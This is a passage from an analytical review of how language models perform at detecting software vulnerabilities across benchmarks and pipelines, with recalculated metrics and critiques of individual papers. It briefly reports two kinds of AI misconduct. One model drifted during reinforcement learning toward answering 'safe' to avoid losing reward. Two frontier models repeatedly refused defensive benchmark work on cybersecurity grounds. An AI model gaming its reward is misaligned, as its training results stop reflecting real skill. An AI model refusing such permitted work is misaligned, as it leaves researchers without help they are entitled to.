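- Shu and colleagues built a second test set of 6,051 functions, in which most of the safe functions are ordinary ones that no fix had changed. With retrieved examples, GPT-3.5 was above chance here, flagging 44% of vulnerable functions and 34% of safe ones. GPT-4o had a net score of 28 points with examples, whether or not it was fine-tuned. UniXcoder, a small trained detector, scored 36. All this fits the hypothesis, since few of these safe functions would have a vulnerable twin.
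- On the original test set, fine-tuned GPT-4o with examples reached 76% accuracy on C and 79% on C++. CodeT5P scored 51% and 52%. A lead that large on the languages where other detectors do worst is suspicious.
- On 3,138 functions from 2024 and 2025, examples raised the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-4o from 55% to 79%. If these examples came from the original training set, which ends in 2023, they couldn't have included twins, and the hypothesis would be in trouble. If they came from the newer functions, they could have. The paper doesn't say which.

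Shu and colleagues present the 2024–2025 result as evidence that GPT-4o wasn't reproducing code from its original training. It may well show that, but if the prompt also included a near-duplicate of the code being tested, that would be a separate leak, and using newer code wouldn't prevent it.

Until someone counts the twins, 58.7% is the safer estimate of what fine-tuning did for GPT-4o. That figure could still be distorted, because both GPT-4o and CodeT5P may have trained on the twins of test functions. Memorising a twin's label would lower a detector's score, while learning what the fix changed would raise it.

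### Larger gains on test programs

Two other studies compared the models on code written to test security tools. In *Advancing Software Vulnerability Detection with Reasoning LLMs* (Qin, Suo and colleagues, 2025), five models each examined 1,346 C and C++ files, 963 of them vulnerable, from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a US government collection of test programs. The prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis and a probability that the file contained a flaw, and a file counted as flagged if that probability was above 50%.

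Labelling every file vulnerable would give an accuracy of 72%, so balanced accuracy is the better guide. The published accuracy and F1 imply approximately these rates, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 79.6 | 94 | 57 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 89.3 | 98 | 31 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 86.4 | 85 | 11 | 87 |
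| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 95.1 | 98 | 11 | 93 |
| o3-mini | yes | 93.4 | 93 | 5 | 94 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the closest match because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. They raised false alarms at the same rate, but DeepSeek-R1 found well over 100 more vulnerable files, and its net score was about 12 points higher. It also produced twice as much text, and its run cost $9.38, compared with $2.85 for DeepSeek-V3.

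Among OpenAI's small models, o3-mini missed more flaws than GPT-4o-mini but raised far fewer false alarms, for a net gain of about 22 points.

Qin and colleagues rank DeepSeek-R1 above o3-mini and report a statistically significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.0037). Nearly three quarters of the files in this set have a flaw, though, so accuracy depends mostly on finding flaws. The two models are about equal on balanced accuracy.

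Hints in the code may have contributed to the high scores. Qin and colleagues removed comments and file names, which often reveal whether a test program is vulnerable. They don't mention changing names inside the code, and many SARD programs have functions with "good" or "bad" in their names. All five models had the same hints, so the hints would affect the overall scores more than the comparison between models.

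Both reasoning models also made some basic mistakes. One short program opened whatever file path the user typed, which would let an attacker read private files. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both put the probability of a flaw at zero. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning covered buffer sizes and text formatting but not where the path might lead.

The second study, *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025), tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of more than 2,000 small Java test cases, about half of them vulnerable. It also tested the models on a version of the suite with renamed variables, methods and classes.

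| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Flagging every case would give an F1 of about 0.67, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.70 reflects very little skill. o3-mini again did better by raising fewer false alarms. With half the cases vulnerable, it flagged about a fifth of the safe ones, while GPT-4o flagged around 70% and GPT-4o-mini more than 80%. It found slightly fewer real flaws than either model. Johnson and colleagues also found that o3-mini took about twice as long as GPT-4o and cost more.

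### o1 and the distilled models

There is less evidence for o1, and it is less encouraging. For *CASTLE*, Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025) had security experts write 250 small C programs, 150 of them with a single flaw. Models had to detect the flaw and name its type and line. They earned 5 points for each correct finding, with a bonus for the most dangerous types, and 2 points for each safe program they cleared. They lost a point for each false alarm.

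*VulnScout-C* (2026) reports CASTLE scores of 954 for GPT-4o, 962 for o1 and 977 for o3-mini. The small trained detector it presents scored 1,068. The 8-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 is worth less than two correct findings. The differences between these three models may be small partly because the CASTLE score penalises a missed flaw more than a false alarm, while o3-mini's largest gains in the other tests came from avoiding false alarms.

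*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (Ceka, Valecha and colleagues, 2024) also tested o1, along with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on real and synthetic functions. Most of the prompts named or described the type of flaw to look for, which makes the task easier. DeepSeek-R1 beat conventional code-scanning tools with every prompt, improving accuracy by up to 31.6%. Because those tools are rule-based, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

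Some studies used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its written reasoning. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, tested two of them on 593 real vulnerabilities from projects including the Linux kernel and Mozilla. Only 27 of these involved a single function, and the average sample was about 300 lines long. With a prompt that told the models to check their own conclusions, the results in percent were:

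| Model | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on patched code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 52.4 | 72.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 45.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 53.0 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Code Llama, 34B | 72.3 | 50.6 | 61.4 |

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that reasoning is well suited to checking patches, while finding flaws depends more on knowledge of code. A simpler explanation is that the distilled models were less likely to call code vulnerable, which helps their scores on patched code and hurts them on unpatched code. The distilled models' average scores are no better than those of the two models trained mainly for programming.

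Distilled models did better in *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), which tested a pipeline that looks up descriptions of similar past flaws. In that pipeline, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, both beat the non-reasoning models. The best result was 29% of pairs correct. Random guessing would get 25%, so it's hard to tell how much skill the result reflects without knowing the share of reversed pairs.

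### Why real functions are harder to reason about

Differences in the prompts don't explain why reasoning helped so much more on SARD and the OWASP Benchmark. Qin and colleagues let every model write out an analysis, which should have narrowed the gap between the reasoning models and the others, while Shu and colleagues let only the reasoning models do so. The gap was still larger on SARD.

Code length may explain why the distilled models struggled with 300-line samples. Dubniczky and colleagues found that language models did very well on small pieces of code, but became less accurate and reported more nonexistent flaws as the code grew. Length is only part of the explanation, though, because reasoning added only a few points in Shu and colleagues' study even though they had removed all the long functions.

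A more likely explanation is that test programs contain the facts needed to reach the answer. In a test program built around `save_label`, the same file might contain the line that passes in 200 characters. A model can follow the number from one line to the next and conclude that the buffer overflows. Some safe cases in the OWASP Benchmark look dangerous only because of a branch that can never run, and a model can rule out that branch by working through its condition. Reasoning models train on step-by-step problems of this kind.

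Models are often shown a real function without those facts, as when `save_label` appears on its own. A model can then only judge whether the missing check looks dangerous, however long it reasons, and a model that answers immediately can make the same judgment.

Label errors also lower scores. Shu and colleagues labelled every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, a loose rule that Ding and colleagues had tightened for PrimeVul. If the fix only tidied a function, a model that correctly classifies it as safe is marked wrong. Test programs have far fewer such errors because their developers add the flaws deliberately.

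Familiarity may have raised the scores on test programs too, since both SARD and the OWASP Benchmark were public long before developers trained these models. But it probably doesn't account for much of the gain from reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, so they had about the same chance to memorise SARD. On the OWASP Benchmark, o3-mini's F1 didn't change when Johnson and colleagues renamed everything.

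## o3, Claude and later models against a 7B model trained to reason

General reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can find some vulnerabilities, but their developers trained them on a wide range of problems. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, December 2025) presents a model of the same name trained specifically to reason about security flaws. It has only 7 billion parameters, yet it had a higher F1 than o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a benchmark the team assembled from existing datasets. Five months later, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer general models on 150 samples from that benchmark.

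### Training on corrected reasoning

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that doesn't reason at length, on reasoning generated by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The training pool had about 13,000 code samples, roughly half of them vulnerable. Most samples were single functions in C, C++ or Python.

1. Each teacher analysed each sample eight times. The team threw out every attempt that ended in a wrong answer and kept the shortest correct one.
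2. Both teachers failed on many samples. For these, the team wrote 73 short hints covering 19 types of flaw and asked the teachers again, which produced about 30% more usable examples.
3. The team removed the hints from the prompts and fine-tuned the student on the code and the teachers' reasoning. The student therefore had to learn to apply the advice without seeing it.
4. DeepSeek-R1 condensed the reasoning, and the team fine-tuned the student again on the shorter versions.

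One of the hints given to the teacher covers overflows like the one in `save_label`. The hint is to look for both lower and upper bounds checks and to recognise an added condition on the data's size as a fix. In Steenhoek and colleagues' study, models often misread such checks.

Several other approaches failed. Models trained on PrimeVul as published performed poorly, which Nie and colleagues attribute to wrong labels and missing context. When they used only repaired functions as safe examples, the model learned shortcuts, so they added ordinary safe functions. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. The model earned full reward on a vulnerable function only if it named the right type of flaw, and it drifted towards calling code safe, probably because that was less risky than naming the wrong type.

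VulnLLM-R also gets more than one attempt at each test sample. It first analyses the code four times to list two to five possible flaw types, then gives a final verdict with that list in the prompt. The team used the same prompts for every model but describes this extra stage only for its own, so some of VulnLLM-R's lead may come from the extra attempts. A simpler use of extra attempts, taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers, brought little or no consistent gain.

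### The test set

The benchmark combines real functions with programs written for testing. Its largest source is Juliet, a suite of test programs from NIST, the US standards institute.

| Part | Sources | Vulnerable | Safe | Flaw types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | SecCodePLT, SVEN | 71 | 71 | 24, of which 6 unseen in training |
| C and C++ functions | SVEN, Juliet, PrimeVul | 507 | 775 | 45, of which 14 unseen in training |
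| Java functions | Juliet | 3,082 | 2,727 | 25 |
| Larger C and C++ samples | SecLLMHolmes, ARVO | 320 | 198 | 3 |

Java accounts for three quarters of the samples, although VulnLLM-R's training data contained no Java.

Nie and colleagues removed comments from the Juliet programs and replaced names containing giveaways such as "good" and "bad". They also removed samples that shared a run of 20 or more tokens with another sample, including across the training and test sets.

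They filtered PrimeVul more heavily. For each function, they asked o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, twice each, whether the code supplied was enough to reach a verdict. If any answer was no, a person checked the function, and the team dropped it if the context was insufficient. They also tried to remove functions with wrong labels.

The test is harder in one respect than a yes-or-no question, because a model must also name the type of flaw by its number in MITRE's catalogue. It gets no credit for flagging a vulnerable function for the wrong reason.

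### VulnLLM-R with and without reasoning

VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 than o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both of its teacher models. The paper's text gives this ranking but not the margins. The model's download page, UCSB-SURFI's *VulnLLM-R-7B*, lists o3-mini instead of o3 among the models VulnLLM-R beat, while the paper's evaluation names o3 throughout.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been running without extended reasoning when the 7B model beat it. The model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and its answers here averaged only 283 tokens. Nie and colleagues also call it a non-reasoning model when they discuss answer length.

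To test whether reasoning helped, they trained a second version of the student to answer immediately. They also trained a version on the teachers' raw reasoning, without filtering, correction or condensing. The table gives the F1 of each.

| Version | Python, all | Python, unseen types | C, all | C, unseen types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
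| No reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

These figures support Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning version performs better, but only for unfamiliar material. On the full Python and C sets, the version without reasoning scored higher. The Python gap could easily be noise because that set has only 142 functions, but the C gap is less likely to be noise because it comes from 1,282.

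Reasoning helped most where the student had seen no training examples of the same kind. Without reasoning, F1 on unseen Python flaws fell to 0.497, and the Java score was 14 points lower. A model that answers immediately seems to learn what familiar flaws look like, and reasoning can help it apply more of its training to new types and languages.

The C result is less certain than the table suggests. Another table in the paper, comparing base models, gives VulnLLM-R an F1 of 0.601 on C and C++ instead of 0.737. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In that comparison, a 32-billion-parameter base model raised the C and C++ score to 0.683 but barely changed the Java score, which was 0.851 against 0.849.

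### How a student can beat its teachers

A small model can outperform the two larger models it learned from because it copies answers that have already been checked against the labels, rather than their typical answers.

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has a 30% chance of judging a particular function correctly. Over eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once. The student trains only on a correct attempt, so it can learn to do reliably what its teacher does occasionally. A second teacher helps because the two tend to make different mistakes, and the written hints add knowledge that neither teacher had applied without them.

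The filter can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict, especially on safe code, where the teacher only has to answer "no". Even so, F1 was 17 points higher than with raw reasoning on C and 18 points higher on Java.

The student also had an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. Its training data came from most of the same collections as the test set, so it could learn what those collections count as vulnerable. The teacher models, o3, and Claude had no such preparation. A version trained only on the labels, without reasoning, still scored higher than VulnLLM-R on the full Python and C sets, so it presumably beat the teachers there too.

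This advantage may even extend to Java. VulnLLM-R never trained on Java, but it did train on Juliet's C and C++ programs, and the Java functions all come from the same suite. That could explain part of its lead over o3, but not the gap between the student's two versions, since both trained on Juliet.

### Newer general models on 150 functions

Dahiya and colleagues at SuperIntel, a company that builds security models, drew a sample from the VulnLLM-R test data. The sample was balanced across C, Java and Python and contained 78 vulnerable functions and 72 safe ones. The researchers gave the same prompts to six general models and one of SuperIntel's own, and again required the exact flaw type.

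SuperIntel's entry, Defense-LLM, is an open model with 80 billion parameters, much larger than VulnLLM-R. The company trained it further on generated examples of attacks and repairs, and trained it to answer "safe" when unsure.

The rates below are percentages. The fifth column is recall minus the false-alarm rate, in points, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | Difference | Printed F1 | F1 on vulnerable class |
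|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 87.3 | 84.6 | 9.7 | 74.9 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Codex 5.3 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 15.3 | 66.8 | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3 | 89.7 | 27.8 | 62.0 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 36.1 | 54.9 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3 | 92.3 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.742 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7 | 89.7 | 45.8 | 43.9 | 0.714 | 0.773 |
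| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 70.7 | 74.4 | 33.3 | 41.0 | 0.705 | 0.725 |

The last two columns differ because Dahiya and colleagues report the average of two F1 scores, one for finding vulnerable functions and one for finding safe ones. Most papers in this field report only the first. Opus 4.7 scores 0.811 on vulnerable functions and 0.736 on safe ones, for an average of 0.774.

All six general models showed real skill, and most missed few flaws. They differed mainly in how much safe code they flagged. Sonnet 4.6 found six more vulnerable functions than the company's model but raised 31 false alarms, compared with 7 for the company's model. On C code, four of the six general models had a recall of at least 95% but a precision of at most 58%, so at least 42% of their flags were wrong.

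Defense-LLM's cautious training explains some of its low false-alarm rate. But caution alone wouldn't give it the largest difference between its detection and false-alarm rates, so it also separated vulnerable code from safe code better than the other models did on these 150 functions.

GPT-5.4 was the only general model that ran without reasoning, and it had the lowest accuracy. Codex 5.3, also from OpenAI, scored nearly 13 points higher, which is consistent with the earlier advantage for reasoning on test programs. Among the models that reasoned, those that reasoned more weren't more accurate. Codex 5.3 used an average of 572 tokens per function, compared with 2,480 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3,261 for Opus 4.7.

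False alarms at these rates become a serious problem when a model checks a whole program. Nie and colleagues tested models that could also look up related code, using projects that included FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. The version they used had two known vulnerabilities among 3,347 functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. If the rates from the 150-function test carried over to FreeRDP, Codex 5.3 would raise about 510 false alarms and Defense-LLM about 325.

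### How firm is the company's lead?

Defense-LLM classified 131 of the 150 functions correctly and Codex 5.3 classified 125. With a sample this small, each accuracy figure has a margin of about 6 points either way, so a six-function lead could easily be due to chance. If two equally good models disagreed on 20 functions, for example, the split would be 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time. Defense-LLM's 14-function lead over Opus 4.7 is more likely to be real.

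Dahiya and colleagues also built the winning model, chose the test and argue in the same paper that cybersecurity needs specialised models. That is a reason to want an independent run, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The VulnLLM-R test data is public, and their paper reports no check for overlap between the 150 functions and the company's training examples, some of which the company generated from known vulnerabilities. Defense-LLM made no mistakes on the Java functions, which all come from Juliet.

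The general models tested may not have been the best available either. The team tried to include Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos but could not complete the runs because of repeated refusals on cybersecurity grounds.

### Can the 2025 and 2026 scores be compared?

The scores from Dahiya and colleagues can't be compared directly with those from Nie and colleagues. Dahiya and colleagues didn't run VulnLLM-R, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or either teacher model, and they used a small sample with a different mix of languages. Their F1 is an average over both classes, and Nie and colleagues don't say whether theirs is too.

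The 2026 sample is balanced across languages, so its scores can be roughly compared with the closest equivalent for VulnLLM-R, the plain average of its scores on Python, C and Java. That average is 0.78 from one of the paper's tables and 0.73 from the other. Codex 5.3 had a printed F1 of 0.83, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81 and Opus 4.7 0.77. The best general models of early 2026 may have caught up with the 7B model or passed it, but these figures are too loosely matched to establish that. Running VulnLLM-R, whose weights are public, on the same 150 functions would settle the question and would take little compute.

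### Why the scores are so much higher than on PrimeVul's pairs

The general models' accuracy of 71% to 83% would be unusually high on PrimeVul's pairs, where GPT-4 reached about 52% and ReVD 58%. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that trained detectors still got only 3.67% to 8.97% of PrimeVul pairs right, with F1 scores of around 42% to 52%.

Newer models can't explain all of the difference, because VulnLLM-R scored lower on other sets of pairs. The benchmark is also easier in several ways, even though models must name the type of flaw.

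Many samples in the test set are self-contained Juliet programs, and some of the safe functions are ordinary code, which is easier to recognize as safe than a repaired function. In the C and C++ part, at least 268 of the 775 safe functions have no vulnerable version in the test set, because it has only 507 vulnerable functions.

The filtering probably also matters. Nie and colleagues removed PrimeVul functions that didn't contain enough information, but some remained. VulnLLM-R flagged one safe function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it, on the grounds that an attacker could swap the file in between. The function probably handles only files in a protected system directory, where an attacker couldn't make the swap, but its code doesn't show that.

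## Conflicting PrimeVul scores for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5

Published PrimeVul scores for the same model can differ widely. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.3% of pairs right, while *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 3.2%. Both papers call the measure pair-correct, but *TREAT* showed the model both versions of a function at once, while *VulInstruct* counted a detection only if the model also explained the flaw correctly.

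Several other high scores come from pipelines, which are programs that call a model several times to reach one verdict. Those scores depend on the program as well as the model.

### Single functions in TREAT

TREAT is a suite of coding tests, one of which uses PrimeVul. For that test, Gao and colleagues drew 200 single functions at random, about half of them vulnerable, and gave them to 26 models with three differently worded prompts. The published rates are consistent with 104 vulnerable functions and 96 safe ones, and the fourth and fifth columns below are calculated from those counts. All figures in the table are percentages.

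| Model | Accuracy | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 47.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.8 | 89.7 | 72.6 | 58.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 83.3 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5 | 67.0 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 44.1 | 69.0 | 73.7 |

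GPT-5 flagged half as many safe functions as GPT-4-turbo, a model more than a year older, and its balanced accuracy is almost 9 points higher. Its F1 is slightly lower, but neither model's F1 means much, because flagging every function in this set would give an F1 of 68.4%.

The 2-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 is well within the noise expected from a sample of 200 functions. Both models' lead over the GPT-4 models is more likely to be real, although PrimeVul's safe functions are mostly ordinary code rather than repaired versions of vulnerable functions. Prompt wording also affected the rankings. In TREAT's comparison of prompts for code review and vulnerability detection, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank ranged from 3rd to 18th.

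### GPT-4.1's 90.8% on pairs

TREAT also includes 200 PrimeVul pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled both versions correctly in 90.8% of them, reversed the labels in 7.0%, marked both as vulnerable in 2.2% and never marked both as safe. Its 90.8% is far above the 7% to 18% of pairs labelled correctly in Cichoń and Dmitruk.

The score is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's 59.8% accuracy on single functions. GPT-4.1 flagged 43% of the safe functions in that test as vulnerable, but only 9% of the repaired functions in the pairs, which should have been harder to recognize as safe.

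The figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because the four outcomes add up to 100%, the figure also appears in the paper's text, and 13 of the 26 models got more than half of the pairs right. Those 13 include GPT-5 with 80.3% and DeepSeek-R1 with 81.7%.

The high scores are explained by the prompt format described in the paper's appendix, in which each model saw both versions together and returned two labels. The second version makes a missing check easy to spot, as with the twins that may have appeared in Shu and colleagues' prompts. The model doesn't have to work out whether the first version would be dangerous on its own. If it assumes that one version in each pair is vulnerable and guesses which, it will be right half the time.

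TREAT's pair scores therefore measure how well models compare two versions of a function, a skill more useful for reviewing patches than for scanning new code.

The order of the two versions may also have affected the results. GPT-3.5 got 13.0% of pairs right and reversed 47.9%. If the order were random, even a model with no skill should reverse about as many pairs as it gets right. Gao and colleagues don't mention shuffling the versions. If the order was fixed, a tendency to choose the second function could explain GPT-3.5's result, and a tendency to choose the first could have raised other models' scores.

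### VulInstruct and a judge for explanations

VulInstruct is a pipeline that extracts security rules from past fixes and vulnerability reports. One example is a rule that a program must check a server's name before trusting its certificate. For each new function, the pipeline retrieves the most relevant rules and gives them to the model with the code.

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the models' explanations. A flag on a vulnerable function counted only if the explanation identified the real flaw. A flag on a repaired function counted as a mistake only if the explanation named the flaw that the repair had removed. A model could therefore flag both versions and still have the pair counted as correct. Two of the authors checked 50 of GPT-5's decisions and agreed with 82% of them.

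With DeepSeek-V3, VulInstruct got 17.2% of pairs right under these rules, compared with 3.9% for the model alone. The paper doesn't give the reversed rate, but the reported net score of 7.4 points implies 9.8%. The test had 838 functions, or 419 pairs, instead of the usual 435.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the pipeline with three other models. One of the published results is impossible, because Claude Sonnet 4 with VulInstruct has a net score of 7.3, higher than its pair-correct rate of 6.9%. The net scores below are therefore calculated from the published accuracy.

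| Model | P-C alone | P-C with VulInstruct | Net score alone | Net score with VulInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 17.2 | −0.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.9 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did slightly better alone than DeepSeek-V3 did with the pipeline. It also gained the least from VulInstruct.

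The judge changes the scores a lot. Fang and colleagues list VulInstruct with DeepSeek-V3 at 50 correct pairs out of 435 (11.5%) and a recall of 86%. Zhu and colleagues' table lists its recall as 38%. The higher recall probably comes from counting plain verdicts. If so, more than half of VulInstruct's correct flags came with a wrong explanation. The trained detector ReVD had a net score of 16 points on plain verdicts and −0.9 with the judge.

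Even for DeepSeek-V3 alone, published pair-correct rates differ by a factor of four. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports 67 of 435 pairs correct (15.4%), while Zhu and colleagues report 3.9%. The net scores are much closer. Wang and Huang's precision and recall imply about 1 point and Zhu and colleagues' accuracy implies −0.2, both indistinguishable from zero.

### VulTrial and AEGIS

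VulTrial runs a mock trial with language model agents. One acts as a security researcher and argues that a function has flaws, and another acts as the function's author and defends it. Agents playing a moderator and a review board then weigh the arguments and reach a verdict.

AEGIS, a pipeline built by Fang and colleagues, first lists suspicious lines in the function and traces their variables through the rest of the program. One agent then argues for and against a flaw using only the collected code, and another checks the reasoning and can overturn the verdict.

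The counts below come from Fang and colleagues' comparison on 435 pairs. It gives net counts but not reversed pairs, so the reversed column is calculated from the reported counts.

| System | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 18 | 20 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 in VulTrial | 68 | 62 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o alone | 40 | 29 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o in VulTrial | 81 | 50 | 7.1 |
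| Fine-tuned GPT-4o in VulTrial | 96 | 51 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in AEGIS | 122 | 63 | 13.6 |

VulTrial nearly quadrupled the number of pairs GPT-3.5 labeled correctly, but it also tripled the number it labeled in reverse. It mostly made the model more likely to give the two versions in a pair different verdicts, without making it much better at telling which one was vulnerable.

VulTrial with GPT-4o got 18.6% of pairs right, twice as many as GPT-4o alone. Its net score was 4.6 points higher, but that gain is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that extra rounds of debate lowered VulTrial's performance by more than 15%.

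AEGIS's net score is more than four standard errors above zero, but its lead over the fine-tuned version of VulTrial is small enough to be due to chance. The 122 correct pairs may slightly overstate AEGIS's performance, because Fang and colleagues tried following between one and ten suspicious lines per function on the test pairs themselves. Following two lines gave the most correct pairs, while three gave 112 and ten gave 93.

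Both reasoning steps raised the net count. Removing the arguments for and against lowered it from 59 pairs to 26, and removing the auditor lowered it to 35. The auditor changed 186 verdicts, nearly all from "vulnerable" to "safe", and 105 of those changes (56%) were correct. Changing the same kind of verdict at random would have been correct about 47% of the time.

Many of the auditor's mistakes involved missing checks, like the one in `save_label`. It is harder to establish from the collected code that no check exists anywhere on the path than to confirm that one does. When the first agent correctly inferred a flaw from a missing check, the auditor often dismissed the inference as speculation.

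AEGIS also had access to the rest of the program, which a model judging a single function doesn't have. Fang and colleagues didn't report DeepSeek-V3.1's score alone or test the full pipeline without that extra code, so it isn't clear how much the model and the extra code each contributed.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* reports a higher pair-correct rate for a third debate pipeline, ReasonVul, which got 40% of PrimeVul pairs right. That is well above the 25% expected from coin flips, so it is evidence of some skill.

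### A rule written from the answer

Wang and Huang's Phoenix, a pipeline of small open models, has the highest score, with 275 of 427 pairs right (64.4%). One model compares the vulnerable and repaired versions and extracts the relevant lines. A second turns the difference into a written rule that the repaired code meets and the vulnerable code breaks, and a third checks each version against that rule.

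For `save_label`, the rule might be that the function must return before copying if `len` exceeds the buffer's size. The third model would then only need to look for that check. The first two models also receive the public description of the flaw and the developer's note on the fix, so the pipeline depends on information that exists only after someone has found the flaw.

Wang and Huang argue that this isn't data leakage, because the third model never sees the two versions together, and that in practice the rules could come from a project's tests or security policies. But each rule in their experiment already contains the difference between the two versions, and they didn't test rules written without the fix, so their 64.4% can't be compared with scores from pipelines that have to find the flaw themselves.

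Phoenix's reversed rate isn't given, but it must be very low. Phoenix made 157 wrong verdicts and got 152 pairs wrong. A reversed pair contains two wrong verdicts, so at most five pairs can be reversed, which puts the net score at about 63 points.

Qwen3.5-9B, the model that does the final check, had an F1 of 0.448 on the full functions without help, compared with 0.825 for the best version of the pipeline. Wang and Huang don't give its pair-correct rate on full functions. With the shortened code but no rule, it got 85 pairs right, and its precision and recall imply a net score of about 15 points. That isn't a clean baseline either, because the first model saw both versions when choosing which lines to keep.

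Phoenix is better evidence that small models can check a specific requirement when told what to look for, though they still made basic mistakes. In one PHP function, a loop was meant to stop when a number fell below zero, but the number's type couldn't hold negative values. The checker passed the function because it had a boundary check, even though that check could never stop the loop.

### How much of the progress comes from pipelines?

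In 2024, GPT-4 had a net score of 4.6 points on PrimeVul's pairs. GPT-4o scored 2.5 alone and 7.1 in the VulTrial pipeline, so any improvement over GPT-4 came from the pipeline. Both differences from GPT-4's score are small enough to be noise.

AEGIS scored 9 points higher than GPT-4, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance. If DeepSeek-V3.1 alone performs like DeepSeek-V3, whose net score is close to zero, then the whole gain comes from the pipeline and its access to the rest of the program.

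RASM-Vul, a pipeline that retrieves similar past vulnerabilities, may have achieved an even larger gain. Wang and Huang list 93 correct pairs for it with DeepSeek-V3. Its precision and recall imply a net score of about 20 points, compared with about 1 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, which would put RASM-Vul ahead of AEGIS despite its lower pair-correct rate. Wang and Huang describe its database only as historical vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether it contained near-copies of the test functions.

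Pipelines therefore account for most of the rise in published pair scores since GPT-4, at least for models that don't reason at length. Reasoning models have also raised scores without a pipeline. Under Zhu and colleagues' stricter scoring, replacing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 raised the net score by 7.6 points, while adding the VulInstruct pipeline to DeepSeek-V3 raised it by 8.0.

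## Sixty-eight models under one protocol in 2026

Much of the disagreement between PrimeVul scores comes from differences in how researchers ran the test. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk removed most of those differences by giving 68 models the same prompt and scoring every answer by the same rule. They then varied the metric, the way of reading verdicts and the output limit one at a time to see how much each could change a score.

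### The set-up

Seven of the models ran through an API, a connection to a company's servers. They were tested on pairs from PrimeVul, four other public collections and the researchers' own pooled set. Four of the public collections supplied 200 pairs each, and SecLLMHolmes, a small hand-checked one, supplied 33. The pooled set supplied 1,000 pairs, 423 of them from PrimeVul. Another 500 involve flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program, so their labels are more reliable than those inferred from a commit.

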